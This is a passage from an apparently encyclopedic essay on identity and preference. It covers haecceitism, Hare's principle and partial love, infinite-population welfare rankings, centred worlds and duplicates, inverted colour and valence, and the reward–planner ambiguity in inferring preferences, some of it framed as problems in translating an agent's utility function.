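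For a utility function, there is the further question of how anyone could come to prefer Castor. No description in the original world fits one sphere and not the other. Murphy introduces an observer who perceives one of the spheres and could name it "Ursula". But the observer breaks the symmetry, since they are looking at only one of the spheres. A wish for Ursula to last longer can then become a wish about the sphere that the observer is looking at, which doesn't require haecceitism. (An identical observer looking at the other sphere would restore the symmetry.)

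### Hare's principle

Even if haecceitism is true, it might be irrational to care about differences that aren't qualitative. The philosopher Caspar Hare has defended this view. A draft of his book *The Limits of Kindness* (2013) includes the principle that a rational person's preferences supervene on the qualitative, meaning that they can't differ unless something qualitative differs. Suppose the states S₁ and S₁* have the same complete qualitative description as each other, and so do S₂ and S₂*. If you are rational and prefer S₁ to S₂, you must also prefer S₁* to S₂*.

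You therefore can't prefer one of two qualitatively identical states to the other. If you preferred x to its duplicate y, we could let S₁ and S₂* be x and let S₂ and S₁* be y. The principle would then require you to prefer y to x as well, which is impossible. So a utility function satisfies the principle exactly when it gives qualitatively identical states the same value.

Hare defends the principle by imagining someone who has heard every qualitative fact about two options and still can't choose between them without knowing which individuals are involved. Hare considers this person as irrational as Derek Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't mind pain as long as it comes on a future Tuesday. Similar principles are common in ethics. According to *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, you can't have a reason to run for the bus on one occasion but not on another unless the two situations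 differ qualitatively. But a principle about what is morally good doesn't automatically apply to preferences. A parent can agree that saving either of two children would be equally good and still want to save their own.

The principle supports a surprising argument for impartiality. Hare assumes that anyone could have been slightly different from how they are. Imagine three possible children: Jack; Jill, who is very different from Jack and better off; and Janus, who is halfway between them in character and in welfare. Suppose Jack could have been like Janus and so could Jill, but Jack and Jill are too different for either to have been like the other. The argument then goes as follows:

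1. If Jack exists, his parent should prefer the Janus world to the actual one, because Jack would be better off in it.
2. If Jill exists, her parent should prefer the actual world to the Janus world, because Jill would be worse off in the Janus world.
3. A preference between the Jill world and the Janus world can't depend on which child exists, because the qualitative descriptions of these worlds are the same either way. So Jack's parent should also prefer the Jill world to the Janus world.
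4. Rational preferences are transitive, so Jack's parent should prefer the Jill world to the actual one.

With more intermediate steps, Hare can connect people who differ much more. We would then have to prefer that better-off strangers existed instead of the people we love.

Elizabeth Harman (2015) worries that the argument is too demanding. It implies that someone who could conceive a healthy child now should wait if a child conceived later would have some special advantage, but waiting doesn't seem morally required. She also points out, and Hare accepts, that when we know two people well, we may be unable to rank their lives or call them equal, and then we can't construct a series of steady improvements from one to the other. The argument therefore applies only partly to the people we know best, because of what we know about them and not because we love them.

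### Loving a particular person

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who has debated the argument with Hare, thinks that Hare's principle assumes what it should prove. Haecceitists believe that haecceities make people who they are, and it isn't obviously absurd to care who benefits or suffers. Caring about haecceities sounds absurd if we know only that they are non-qualitative properties. Someone who thought that identity didn't matter would already be impartial. Chappell has also objected to the principle by citing self-locating desires, such as a parent's wish to spare their own child and not the child's exact duplicate elsewhere.

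In *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* (2011), Chappell considers the parent of a disabled son, Jack, and a long series of worlds in which the child gradually becomes less like Jack and better off. The parent can reasonably prefer the last world that still contains Jack to the next, where the child is slightly happier but isn't Jack. The boundary may be vague, but the parent can still prefer a world that clearly contains Jack to a later one that clearly doesn't.

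Hare replied by separating what we wish for from what we would choose if we didn't know which world was actual. A parent who knows that Jack exists can be glad of it and celebrate his birthdays. But a parent who didn't know which of two neighbouring worlds was actual should hope for the one in which their child, whoever it is, is better off. Hare calls this "active favoring" and argues that it must be transitive.

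Chappell found the first part of this reply fairly convincing but returned to both in a review of the published book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Suppose Amy loves her deaf son, Dale, but begins to suspect that a demon has planted her memories of him and that her real son is Hamish, who is happier and can hear. It seems reasonable for her to go on hoping that Dale is real. On transitivity, suppose B is a slightly happier version of A, and C is a slightly happier version of B but too different to be A. We might favour B over A for A's sake and C over B for B's sake. But if the only options are A and C, choosing C doesn't make anyone better off than they would otherwise have been, so we aren't obliged to favour it.

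This defence of love for a particular person creates a problem for an agent with a utility function. If the preference between two children depends on which of them actually exists, or on which other options are available, a fixed assignment of numbers to states can't represent it. The agent would have to change its utility function whenever it changed its mind about who existed.

Many attachments don't create this problem. A reader commenting on *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* traces our partiality for friends and family to experiences we have shared with them but not with a replica. If that is right, a parent who prefers Jack to a perfect copy made yesterday isn't relying on haecceities, because only Jack grew up in the parent's house. An agent that has to look after Jack could translate its goal as looking after the child with that history. The translation would be ambiguous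 only if the new model contained another household exactly like Jack's.

### Infinitely many people

One might expect that an impartial agent should simply be indifferent when people trade places. With infinitely many people, this can conflict with caring about each of them. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, study rankings of worlds, where a world w assigns a level of welfare to each of infinitely many people. For any permutation π, a rearrangement of the people, π(w) is the world with the welfare levels rearranged accordingly. They distinguish two ideas of impartiality:

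- Anonymity: w and π(w) are equally good.
- Permutation Invariance: w is at least as good as v exactly when π(w) is at least as good as π(v).

As with the agent on the endless line, a ranking can be invariant without being indifferent. An endless row contains one person for each integer, all exactly alike except in welfare. Person 0 and everyone to the right have welfare 1, and everyone to the left has welfare 0. If the welfare levels shift one place to the right, person 0 drops from 1 to 0 and nobody else is affected. Anonymity implies that nothing has got worse. But Goodman and Lederman also assume Strong Pareto, the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Strong Pareto implies that the world before the shift is better, and Permutation Invariance allows that.

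Hare's principle has the same problem as Anonymity here. Both worlds consist of an endless row of people, happy to the right of some point and unhappy to the left, so they are qualitatively identical and the principle forbids preferring either one. But kindness to person 0 requires preferring the first. Harman reports that Hare's book reaches a related conclusion, that we can't be benevolent towards everyone if there are infinitely many people.

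Permutation Invariance and Strong Pareto are consistent with each other, but together they imply that some worlds are incomparable. Goodman and Lederman credit this result to Askell. In one example, the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world w, the even-numbered people have welfare 1 and the odd-numbered people have welfare 0. In world v, these welfare levels are swapped.

- Suppose w is better than v. Exchange 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. This turns w into v and v into w, so by Permutation Invariance v is also better than w, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out v being better than w.
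- Suppose instead that they are equally good. Let w⁻ be the same as w except that person 2 has 0. By Strong Pareto, w is better than w⁻, so v is better than w⁻ too. Now exchange 1 with 4, 3 with 6, 5 with 8, and so on, leaving person 2 alone. This turns v into w⁻ and w⁻ into v, so w⁻ is also better than v, which is another contradiction.

So neither world is better, and they aren't equally good. An agent that accepts both axioms can't have a utility function over all these worlds, because the function would have to rank one of the two above the other or rank them as equal.

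Some economists avoid many such gaps by adding up welfare person by person in a fixed order and comparing the running totals. By this method v is better than w, because v's running total is never smaller than w's and is larger after every odd-numbered person. But exchanging person 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on reverses the result, so the method violates Permutation Invariance.

Goodman and Lederman's main theorem identifies how much an agent can compare without relying on the numbering. It covers worlds that each contain only finitely many different levels of welfare, and it uses a third axiom, Quasi-Independence: if w is at least as good as v, this remains true when we mix each of them with any third world, person by person and in the same proportions. By the theorem, one ranking includes every "at least as good as" comparison found in any ranking that satisfies all three axioms. In this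 ranking, w is at least as good as v if the differences in welfare, w(x) − v(x), add up to zero or more, or to positive infinity, in whatever order we add them.

For these worlds, the rule compares total gains with total losses if only finitely many people are affected. If infinitely many people gain and only finitely many lose, the change is an improvement. If infinitely many gain and infinitely many lose, the worlds are incomparable, as with the odd- and even-numbered people.

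Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that the principles behind Quasi-Independence exclude some egalitarian views. They also show that the theorem fails for worlds with infinitely many levels of welfare. Suppose infinitely many people gain 1 each, while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total gain and the total loss are both infinite, so the sum has no definite value. But for any given positive amount, only finitely many of the losses are larger, and a ranking can count the change as an improvement without violating the axioms.

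## Preferences about oneself in a world with duplicates

People can have preferences about themselves without identifying themselves by a name or description. Someone who hopes to be paid hopes that *they* will be paid, whatever they are called. Such preferences are indexical, meaning that who they are about depends on who has them, just as who "I" refers to depends on who is speaking. If the world contains an exact duplicate of this person, even a complete description of the world isn't enough to determine which of the two the hope is about.

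### Two iron spheres

Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, imagines a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron. Both are a mile across, with the same temperature, colour and so on. They also have the same relations, since each is at a certain distance from a sphere exactly like itself. The article is a dialogue in which one speaker uses the spheres to argue that two things can share all their properties. The other wants to call one of the spheres "a", but the first replies that nobody can do this just by thinking, any more than they can name a daisy by calling it the one that a child would pick first if a child came along. A visitor could name the sphere on their left but, like Murphy's observer, would break the symmetry.

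A half-turn about an axis midway between the spheres swaps them but leaves the state of the universe unchanged, so a utility function defined on states of the whole universe can't favour either sphere.

The example also works with people in it. Black's defender suggests adding a mirror image of everything on the far side of a plane, so that two Napoleons lose two Battles of Waterloo. The sceptic objects that one Napoleon would have his heart on the wrong side. The defender then proposes duplicating everything through a central point. In three dimensions that also reverses left and right, but duplicating everything by a half-turn about an axis does not.

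One could also deny that there are two spheres. Adams (1979), in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, discusses Ian Hacking's suggestion that we could equally well describe a single sphere in a tightly curved space, where a straight journey away from the sphere leads back to it. This is in effect a quotient that merges things instead of states. It creates a problem for values, because if each sphere had one person in pain on it, the new description would contain one person in pain instead of two. Calosi and Varzi, in *Back to Black*, present a similar objection to the view that the universe contains one sphere in two places. Someone who holds this view can't distinguish that universe from one with a single sphere in a single place. Adams finds it very plausible that there is a real difference between having one sphere and having two.

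Adams also imagines people living on the spheres. As in Murphy's case, Castor outlasts Pollux in one possible world and Pollux outlasts Castor in another. Kment's *Haecceitism, Chance, and Counterfactuals* describes a similar pair of worlds as one world turned 180 degrees. But Adams points out that for a person on Castor, the difference is between being annihilated and somebody else being annihilated instead. Adams concludes that the two worlds are different, which is a form of haecceitism. However, the person could be just as afraid if there were only one such possible world, since it would still contain a doomed inhabitant and a safe one.

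### The two gods

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) describes two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, so they know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is, so the knowledge they lack is not about what their world is like.

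Haecceitists might say that the gods don't quite know which world is theirs, because there is another world in which they have traded places. Lewis replies that we can tell them which world is theirs too. A god who knows he isn't in the other world still doesn't know which of two mountains in his own world he lives on.

The same goes for desires. Suppose each god wants the world to be exactly as it is, but doesn't care which god he is. If one of them came to prefer being the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new preference without wanting the world to be any different. No utility function on worlds can represent this preference, because the preference gives different values to two positions in the same world.

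The usual solution is a centred world, which is a possible world with a marked individual. Lewis credits the idea to W. V. Quine, whose example is a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. In a world with two similar cats, one on a roof and one in a dog's jaws, the cat both gets its wish and meets the fate it fears, unless we mark which cat it is. (Quine marked a point in space and time instead of an individual.)

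A utility function on centred worlds assigns a number U(w, i) to each world w and marked individual i. We can also mark a time, which allows for preferences about the present. For example, Lewis looks forward to the end of graduate admissions and will be pleased when it comes, although he already knows the date.

Lewis thinks decision theory needs very little change. Probabilities and utilities apply to centred worlds, and we calculate expected utilities as before. For example, an amnesiac knows that he is lost in a library at either Stanford or Harvard, and that another amnesiac is lost in the other one. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Harvard. If both men go down, a single world contains one good outcome and one bad outcome, and each man needs to distinguish between these outcomes to decide what to do.

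### One payment and two duplicates

To see what a symmetry does to an indexical preference, suppose that duplicates 1 and 2 wake up in identical rooms. One of them will be paid 10 and the other 0. Each wants money only for themselves. There are four centred states:

| Who is paid | Who I am | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |

Exchanging the duplicates must also move the centre, because the marked person moves with everything else. The exchange therefore turns the first state into the last and the second into the third, and vice versa. The utility function has the same value for both states in each pair, so it is invariant. The quotient has two states, "I am paid" and "I am not paid", and the goal can still be expressed in terms of them.

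The goal runs into trouble if the agent adopts a model of the whole world without a centre. To translate the goal, the agent has to replace "I" with one of the duplicates, and nothing in the new model favours either choice:

| Who is paid | Utility if "I" means 1 | Utility if "I" means 2 | Orbit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

These are rival translations. In this model, exchanging the duplicates turns one row into the other, so a quotient merges the rows into a single state, "one of the duplicates is paid". That state has value 5 if we assign it the average over the orbit.

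The average changes what the agent wants, because it equals half the total paid to both duplicates. Suppose someone tells the agent that it is the duplicate who will get nothing, and offers to redirect the payment to it for a fee of 2. Accepting raises the agent's utility from 0 to 8 under the original goal but lowers it from 5 to 4 under the averaged goal, so an agent with the averaged goal refuses. The selfish agent has become impartial because its model leaves out which duplicate it is. To avoid this, the agent should add the centre to its model before taking a quotient.

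### How likely am I to be the duplicate?

An agent that keeps the centre must still decide how likely it is to be each duplicate. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), argues that the probabilities should be equal. In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a moon base when he receives a message from senders he knows never lie. It says that a duplicate of him, in a replica of the base, is reading the same message and will be tortured unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should now be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

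The principle covers only people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable. It doesn't imply that you should take seriously the possibility that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world.

Elga's argument for it concerns a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate then wake up, unable to tell who is who. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes up:

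1. The probability of heads is 10%, because Al has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It would still be 10% if he learned that he was Al, because the duplication didn't depend on the coin.
3. It would also be 10% if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Claims 2 and 3 imply that "tails and I am Al" is as probable as "tails and I am the duplicate". Since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. Claim 2 then gives "heads and I am Al" 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al is therefore equally likely to be either person.

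The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Someone was going to wake up with the same experiences either way, so waking up seems to be no evidence about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this step assumes the principle it is meant to establish. If Al were 80% confident of being Al, the two possibilities in claim 3 would have probabilities of 8% and 18%, so the probability of heads would be 8/26, or about 31%. It is 10% only if he was 50% confident of being Al. Elga's reason for the third claim might still be good, but someone who doubts the principle has little reason to accept it.

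Weatherson argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that principles of this kind confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who has no idea which duplicate they are may not be in the same position as someone who knows that a coin is fair. Elga also admits some discomfort with the consequences. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by creating hundreds of brains with experiences like his, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. His enemies could respond by creating thousands that would be tortured if they did not surrender.

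Even if Elga is right about the probabilities, they don't determine what Dr. Evil should want. If he cares about not being tortured himself, an even chance of being the duplicate is a strong reason to surrender. But if he cares only about destroying the Earth, he should refuse, because refusing achieves his aim if he is Dr. Evil and sacrifices nothing he cares about if he is the duplicate. Elga also separates what to believe from what to want, and defends a principle only about belief.

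In the payment example, a selfish agent that assigns equal probability to being each duplicate expects 5, the same as the orbit average. The two values match only while the agent doesn't know which duplicate it is, as the offer to redirect the payment shows.

### A parent in a mirror universe

Chappell uses an indexical preference as a counterexample to Hare's principle that rational preferences can't depend on non-qualitative differences. The case develops suggestions by Adam Elga and another philosopher. The two halves of a universe are exactly alike until a certain moment, when someone tortures a child in one half but not the child's duplicate in the other. You are the parent of one of the children. Consider three possibilities:

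- Your child suffers a little.
- Your child suffers a lot.
- The duplicate child suffers a lot.

If a parent's child has a duplicate, the outcome in which their own child suffers a lot has the same qualitative description as the outcome in which the other child suffers a lot. The parent should prefer their own child suffering a little to their own child suffering a lot, so Hare's principle requires them to prefer it to the other child suffering a lot as well. But it seems reasonable for a parent to prefer that the other child suffer a lot than that their own child suffer a little.

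This preference doesn't depend on haecceitism. Someone who thinks the second and third possibilities are one world can still say that it contains two parents, one whose child suffers and one whose child doesn't, and that you care which parent you are.

Hare could reply by applying the principle to centred worlds. The qualitative description would then include "the child of the marked person suffers", so the second and third possibilities would no longer match. The revised principle would allow the parent's preference but still rule out preferences that depend on bare identities. Chappell argues that preferences may also depend on which possible world is actual, which would support the parent who prefers Jack to a happier child. The mirror universe by itself supports only the claim that preferences can depend on one's position within a world.

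### Can an agent act without "I"?

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that agents need indexical beliefs or desires in order to act. François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. One explanation is that he believes "I am François" and wants not to be shot himself. Cappelen and Dever think it could be enough that he believes François is in danger, wants François to be safe, and believes that ducking will save François.

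Cappelen and Dever offer several models of how an agent could act without indexical attitudes. In one, an agent forms intentions about all sorts of people and carries out those that match the actions it can perform. In another, a helpful god sees what François believes and wants, and moves his body accordingly. They don't say that people actually work in these ways, because they need only one possible case to refute the claim that indexical attitudes are necessary for action.

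In such a model, if two exact duplicates are both called François, the god can't tell from their beliefs and desires alone whose body to move. It also has to notice which body the beliefs belong to. This can produce the right action, but the link between mind and body still carries the information that a centre would have recorded. Someone who translates the agent's goal into a new model has to preserve that link.

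In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan separates the question of what action requires from the question of whether indexical attitudes create a special problem for theories of belief and desire. Ninan argues that they do, because we expect the content of an attitude both to explain what people do and to determine when they agree, and no single object can play both roles. In the payment example, the duplicates have the same utility function on centred worlds, since both want to be paid. This explains why they behave alike, but they are still rivals, because they want different people to get the money.

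### Worlds without oneself

Lewis wanted to treat every desire as a desire about one's own position. On this view, wanting a world without avoidable misery means wanting to live in one. He compared a saintly crusader who wants this to a snob who wants to live in a better part of town.

Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that some desires concern worlds in which the person doesn't exist, such as the wish never to have been born. A centred world can't represent this wish, because the person isn't there to put at the centre. Wanting to die is different, because we can represent it by marking someone whose life ends early.

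More ordinary desires cause the same problem. Nolan would prefer a world in which his parents were happy and childless to one in which someone tortured them to death before his conception, though he exists in neither. Many people are glad that the Axis lost the Second World War, and want it to have lost even in worlds where they never existed. If they only wanted to live in a world where the Axis lost, they would have no preference between its victory and defeat in worlds without them.

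A defender of Lewis could answer that these worlds don't matter for decisions, since anyone who makes a decision exists. Nolan accepts that Lewis's model is adequate for some purposes, but desires about such worlds can affect what people regret, and even what they choose if they have strange enough beliefs. Someone who wishes never to have existed might pay a fraud who claims to have a time machine that can erase people from history.

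We can meet Nolan's objection and keep centred worlds by also defining the utility function on worlds without a centre, for cases in which the agent is absent. An agent could then want to be paid, and also want its parents to be happy in a world where it was never born. When the agent changes its model, it would have to translate both parts of this utility function, but it would need to identify which individual is "I" only for the part defined on centred worlds.

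## Swapped colours and swapped pleasure and pain

Dr. Evil and his duplicate have indistinguishable experiences, but philosophers have also imagined people who behave alike and have different experiences. In 1689 John Locke suggested that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and could tell the flowers apart. Locke thought that nobody could discover the difference, because one man's mind can't pass into another man's body.

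If such swaps are possible, any utility function about how experiences feel has competing translations. An agent that wants people to feel pleasure and not pain has to identify what represents pleasure in each new model of them. If the model records only what people do, it may fit equally well with pleasure and pain swapped.

### The inverted spectrum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* restates Locke's idea using a circle of hues. Red, yellow, green and blue sit at equal intervals around it, and each has a pure shade that doesn't look like a mixture, whereas every shade of orange or purple does. Red is opposite green, because nothing looks reddish-green, and blue is opposite yellow. Suppose someone called Invert experiences every hue the way you experience the opposite one. Ripe tomatoes give Invert the experience you get from grass, but Invert learned the word "red"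 from people pointing at tomatoes, so you both call tomatoes red.

Philosophers call the qualities that differ here "qualia", meaning what it is like to have an experience. Papers by Sydney Shoemaker in 1982 and Ned Block in 1990 made the case central to modern philosophy of mind. Block used it against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, such as making people stop at traffic lights. If Invert's experiences play the same roles as yours and still differ, functionalism has left something out. The logical positivists instead called the supposed difference meaningless because nobody could verify it, in effect treating the two cases as one situation.

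To restate the question in terms of automorphisms, let the states of a model be colour experiences, and let d(x, y) measure how different x looks from y. An automorphism g must preserve these differences, so d(gx, gy) = d(x, y) for every pair. Someone whose experiences g had rearranged would therefore make the same similarity judgements as everyone else. The four pure hues lie on the circle like the corners of a square, so the square's eight symmetries are candidates. A rotation by an eighth of a turn is not a candidate, because it would turn pure red into orange, and Invert would see a mixture where other people see a pure hue.

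### Is colour space symmetric?

Colours also vary in lightness and in saturation, which is how vivid the hue is. Yellow is most vivid at a higher lightness than red or blue. After a half-turn of the circle, Invert would judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows", and other people would disagree. This difference singles out yellow, just as painting one of the four rooms red singles out that room. At most two of the eight moves remain, the identity and the flip that exchanges red with green.

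In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer described three exchanges that avoid the problem with yellow. One is the flip between red and green. The others also exchange black with white, so that light, vivid yellows trade places with dark, vivid blues. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further asymmetries that might reveal them:

| Exchange | What might reveal it |
|---|---|
| Red with green | Light red has its own name, "pink", but light green doesn't |
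| Blue with yellow, and black with white | Dark yellow is brown, which looks quite different from yellow, but light blue still looks blue |
| All three pairs | Washed-out bluish red is pink, but washed-out greenish yellow still looks greenish yellow |

The names may matter less than the looks, since a language could easily acquire a word for light green. A harder difference to dismiss is that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. The Munsell colour system reflects this by adding purple as a main hue alongside red, yellow, green and blue, which makes the stretch from red to blue twice as long as the stretch between any other neighbouring pair of those four. Each of Palmer's exchanges would replace this long stretch with a shorter one, so Invert would have too few experiences for all the purples and would fail to distinguish some that other people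 can.

However, the first circle had four equally spaced hues and no such asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* caution against assuming that exactly one colour space is the real one. As with the four rooms, the symmetries depend on which facts the model includes.

Shoemaker replied that the details of human colour vision don't matter, because we can imagine someone who sees only black, white and greys, and whose light and dark shades could be swapped. Block suggested people whose genes make light green as natural to name as pink. If either kind of person is possible, the argument against functionalism can use them instead of us. Hilbert and Kalderon answer both replies by arguing that every possible colour space must be asymmetric.

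Even if colour space is asymmetric, someone could have a completely unfamiliar set of experiences that are related to one another exactly as our colours are. Their model would be isomorphic to ours, but neither model would need to have a symmetry. According to Palmer's "isomorphism constraint", behaviour can reveal the relations among someone's experiences but not which experiences have those relations.

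Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with all the same relations, so such a case isn't logically possible. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, accepts the isomorphism constraint but thinks it is compatible with functionalism. He adds that the nature of a colour experience also depends on relations to things outside the colour space. For example, red seems warm and blue seems cool, perhaps for reasons other than learned associations. An exchange of colours would have to preserve these relations too. Viger (1999), in *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences*, objects that the "color machine" in Palmer's thought experiment is far simpler than any system with our colour relations would be.

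### Matching colours without labels

We can look for symmetries in real judgements by comparing people without assuming that one person's red corresponds to another's. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) did this with 93 colours. The participants were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. They rated online how different the two colours in a pair looked. There are 4,371 pairs, counting each colour with itself, and nobody rated more than 162, so the researchers pooled the ratings of groups of 128 people.

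Let D_ij be the difference between colours i and j for one group, and D′_kl the difference between colours k and l for another. The method looks for a table Γ that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where Γ_ik is the weight on matching the first group's colour i with the second group's colour k, and the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Suppose red and orange differ by 2, red and blue by 5, and orange and blue by 6. If another person's three colours have the same differences, we can identify red as the one in both the 2 and the 5. But if red and orange were both 6 from blue, we could exchange them without changing the sum. This is the same tie as in de Blanc's score. (Researchers also use label-free methods to match the internal representations of neural networks.)

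Kawakita's group had already used the method on language models. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4 the 93 colours as text codes and asked for the same ratings. For comparison, they calculated differences from two standard numerical descriptions of colour, RGB and LAB. The table shows how often a colour's likeliest partner was the same colour:

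| Comparison | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Two groups with typical vision | 51% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% |
| Typical and GPT-4 | 91.4% |
| Typical and GPT-3.5 | 11.8% |
| Typical and RGB | 5.4% |
| Typical and LAB | 4.3% |
| Chance | 1.1% |

The figures for pairs of human groups are averages over 20 random selections of people. When two groups with typical vision were matched, errors were usually small, and the correct partner was among the five likeliest for 94% of colours. If exchanging red with green had been an exact symmetry of these ratings, the correct and reversed matchings would have tied, and noise would have reversed about half of the comparisons. The 94% average rules out such a symmetry in these ratings, but not in colour space as a whole, because a selection of 93 colours can be asymmetric even if the full space is symmetric.

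Colour-blind people judge reds and greens to be similar, which was apparently enough to prevent a match with typical vision. In the example that Kawakita and colleagues present in detail, the two sets of ratings still had a correlation of 0.66. Correlation can miss such differences because it is calculated with red already paired with red. LAB had a correlation of 0.71 with people, not far below GPT-4's 0.77, but its matches were near chance.

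The comparison that makes GPT-4 seem to match people better than they match each other is unfair, because the 2024 study by Kawakita and colleagues averaged the ratings of all the participants with typical vision, while the later study compared groups of 128, whose averages are noisier. Words capture some kinds of perception less well. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the method to visual judgements and verbal descriptions of materials, and found that the two agreed only on broad categories.

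### From similarity to experience

None of this shows that two people have the same experience of red. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. To explain why, they point to the language models, which they don't claim are conscious even when the models' similarity ratings are human-like. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point against press coverage that presented the research as strong evidence that we all see the same colours.

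Similarity ratings have further problems. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues compared children's ratings with adults'. They concluded that the structure of colour experience is similar at all the ages they tested, with subtle developmental changes. *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (Bosten and Franklin, 2025) showed that noisier data from younger children could explain the apparent changes. Bosten and Franklin also doubt that the ratings reveal anything about qualia.

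Brain scans don't settle the question either. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels could predict from brain activity which colour a person was seeing, and that the patterns were similar across 15 people. Bartels says the result can't tell us how it feels to see red.

*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (Oizumi, Lim and Kanai, 2026) proposes a structural theory based on orbits and quotients. Suppose that moving a cat across a picture changes a viewer's neural state in a corresponding, regular way. The neural states for that cat in all its different positions form an orbit. In the theory, the orbit corresponds to the experience of a cat, and the position within the orbit corresponds to where the cat appears. The theory keeps both, whereas a simple quotient would discard the position. The theory predicts that people whose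 brains have the same symmetries have orbits of the same overall shape, but that the relations between experiences of cats, dogs and so on depend on what each person has learned.

The theory also represents hue as a circle. A circle keeps its shape when rotated, so two people with the same circle of hues needn't have red in the same place on it. Asymmetries would help to fix red's place, and Oizumi and colleagues acknowledge that real perceptual spaces have many. They treat exact symmetry as an idealisation and don't try to decide whether qualia consist in relations or have a nature of their own.

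### Could pleasure and pain trade places?

Swapping the colours people experience would rarely make their lives better or worse, but swapping their pleasure and pain would. The felt goodness or badness of an experience is called its valence. Imagine someone called Reverse who feels pleasure whenever you would feel pain, and vice versa. Reverse still pulls a hand away from a hot stove, winces, says that it hurts and asks for a painkiller.

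The result depends on how much of Reverse's mind the exchange leaves unchanged. If it preserves only outward behaviour, Reverse enjoys the burn and is presumably frustrated when the hand moves away. If it also preserves thoughts and wishes, Reverse believes that the burn hurts and wants it to stop, so it is hard to see in what sense Reverse feels pleasure.

A functionalist would say that once we fix the role each feeling plays, there is nothing left to exchange. In a simple model, pleasure makes people approach things and pain makes them avoid things. If we exchange the feelings and keep the behaviour, pleasure now leads to avoidance, so the exchange isn't an automorphism. Someone who thinks Reverse is possible must say that the links between feelings and behaviour can differ from person to person. The functionalist replies that "pain" just means whatever state makes people want it to stop,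 so what Reverse feels at the stove is pain.

This reply seems more convincing for valence than for colour. The look of red doesn't seem to require any particular behaviour, but a feeling would hardly be bad if nobody who had it wanted it to end. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, report that they feel pain but don't mind it, and they make little effort to avoid it. This suggests that the sensation of pain can occur without its badness, and that the motivation to avoid pain disappears along with the badness. An opponent can still insist that the badness is distinct from the wish to escape that it causes, and that something else could have caused the same wish.

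As with colour, asymmetries limit which exchanges are possible. If people could distinguish eight levels of pain but only five of pleasure, Reverse would have five levels of feeling for eight grades of injury and would confuse some of them. Approach and avoidance also differ in what an animal can learn from them. An animal that approaches a bush to look for berries finds out whether there are any, but if it avoids the bush because of a snake, it never finds out that the snake has left. Mistaken fears can therefore last longer than mistaken hopes.

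These differences help an observer distinguish approach from avoidance. But the observer can infer from them which feeling is bad only by already assuming that the bad feeling goes with avoidance. Someone who thinks Reverse is possible rejects that assumption.

### A reward and its negative

A similar ambiguity appears when we try to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two parts. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. We observe only the behaviour p(R).

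For any planner p, they define a negative planner −p, which does with R what p would do with −R:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

If we negate both the planner and the reward, the two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

Suppose that someone can put a hand on a cushion or on a hot stove. R gives the cushion 1 and the stove −1, so −R gives the cushion −1 and the stove 1. A greedy planner picks the action with the highest reward, and its negative picks the one with the lowest:

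| Planner | With R | With −R |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Cushion | Stove |
| Anti-greedy | Stove | Cushion |

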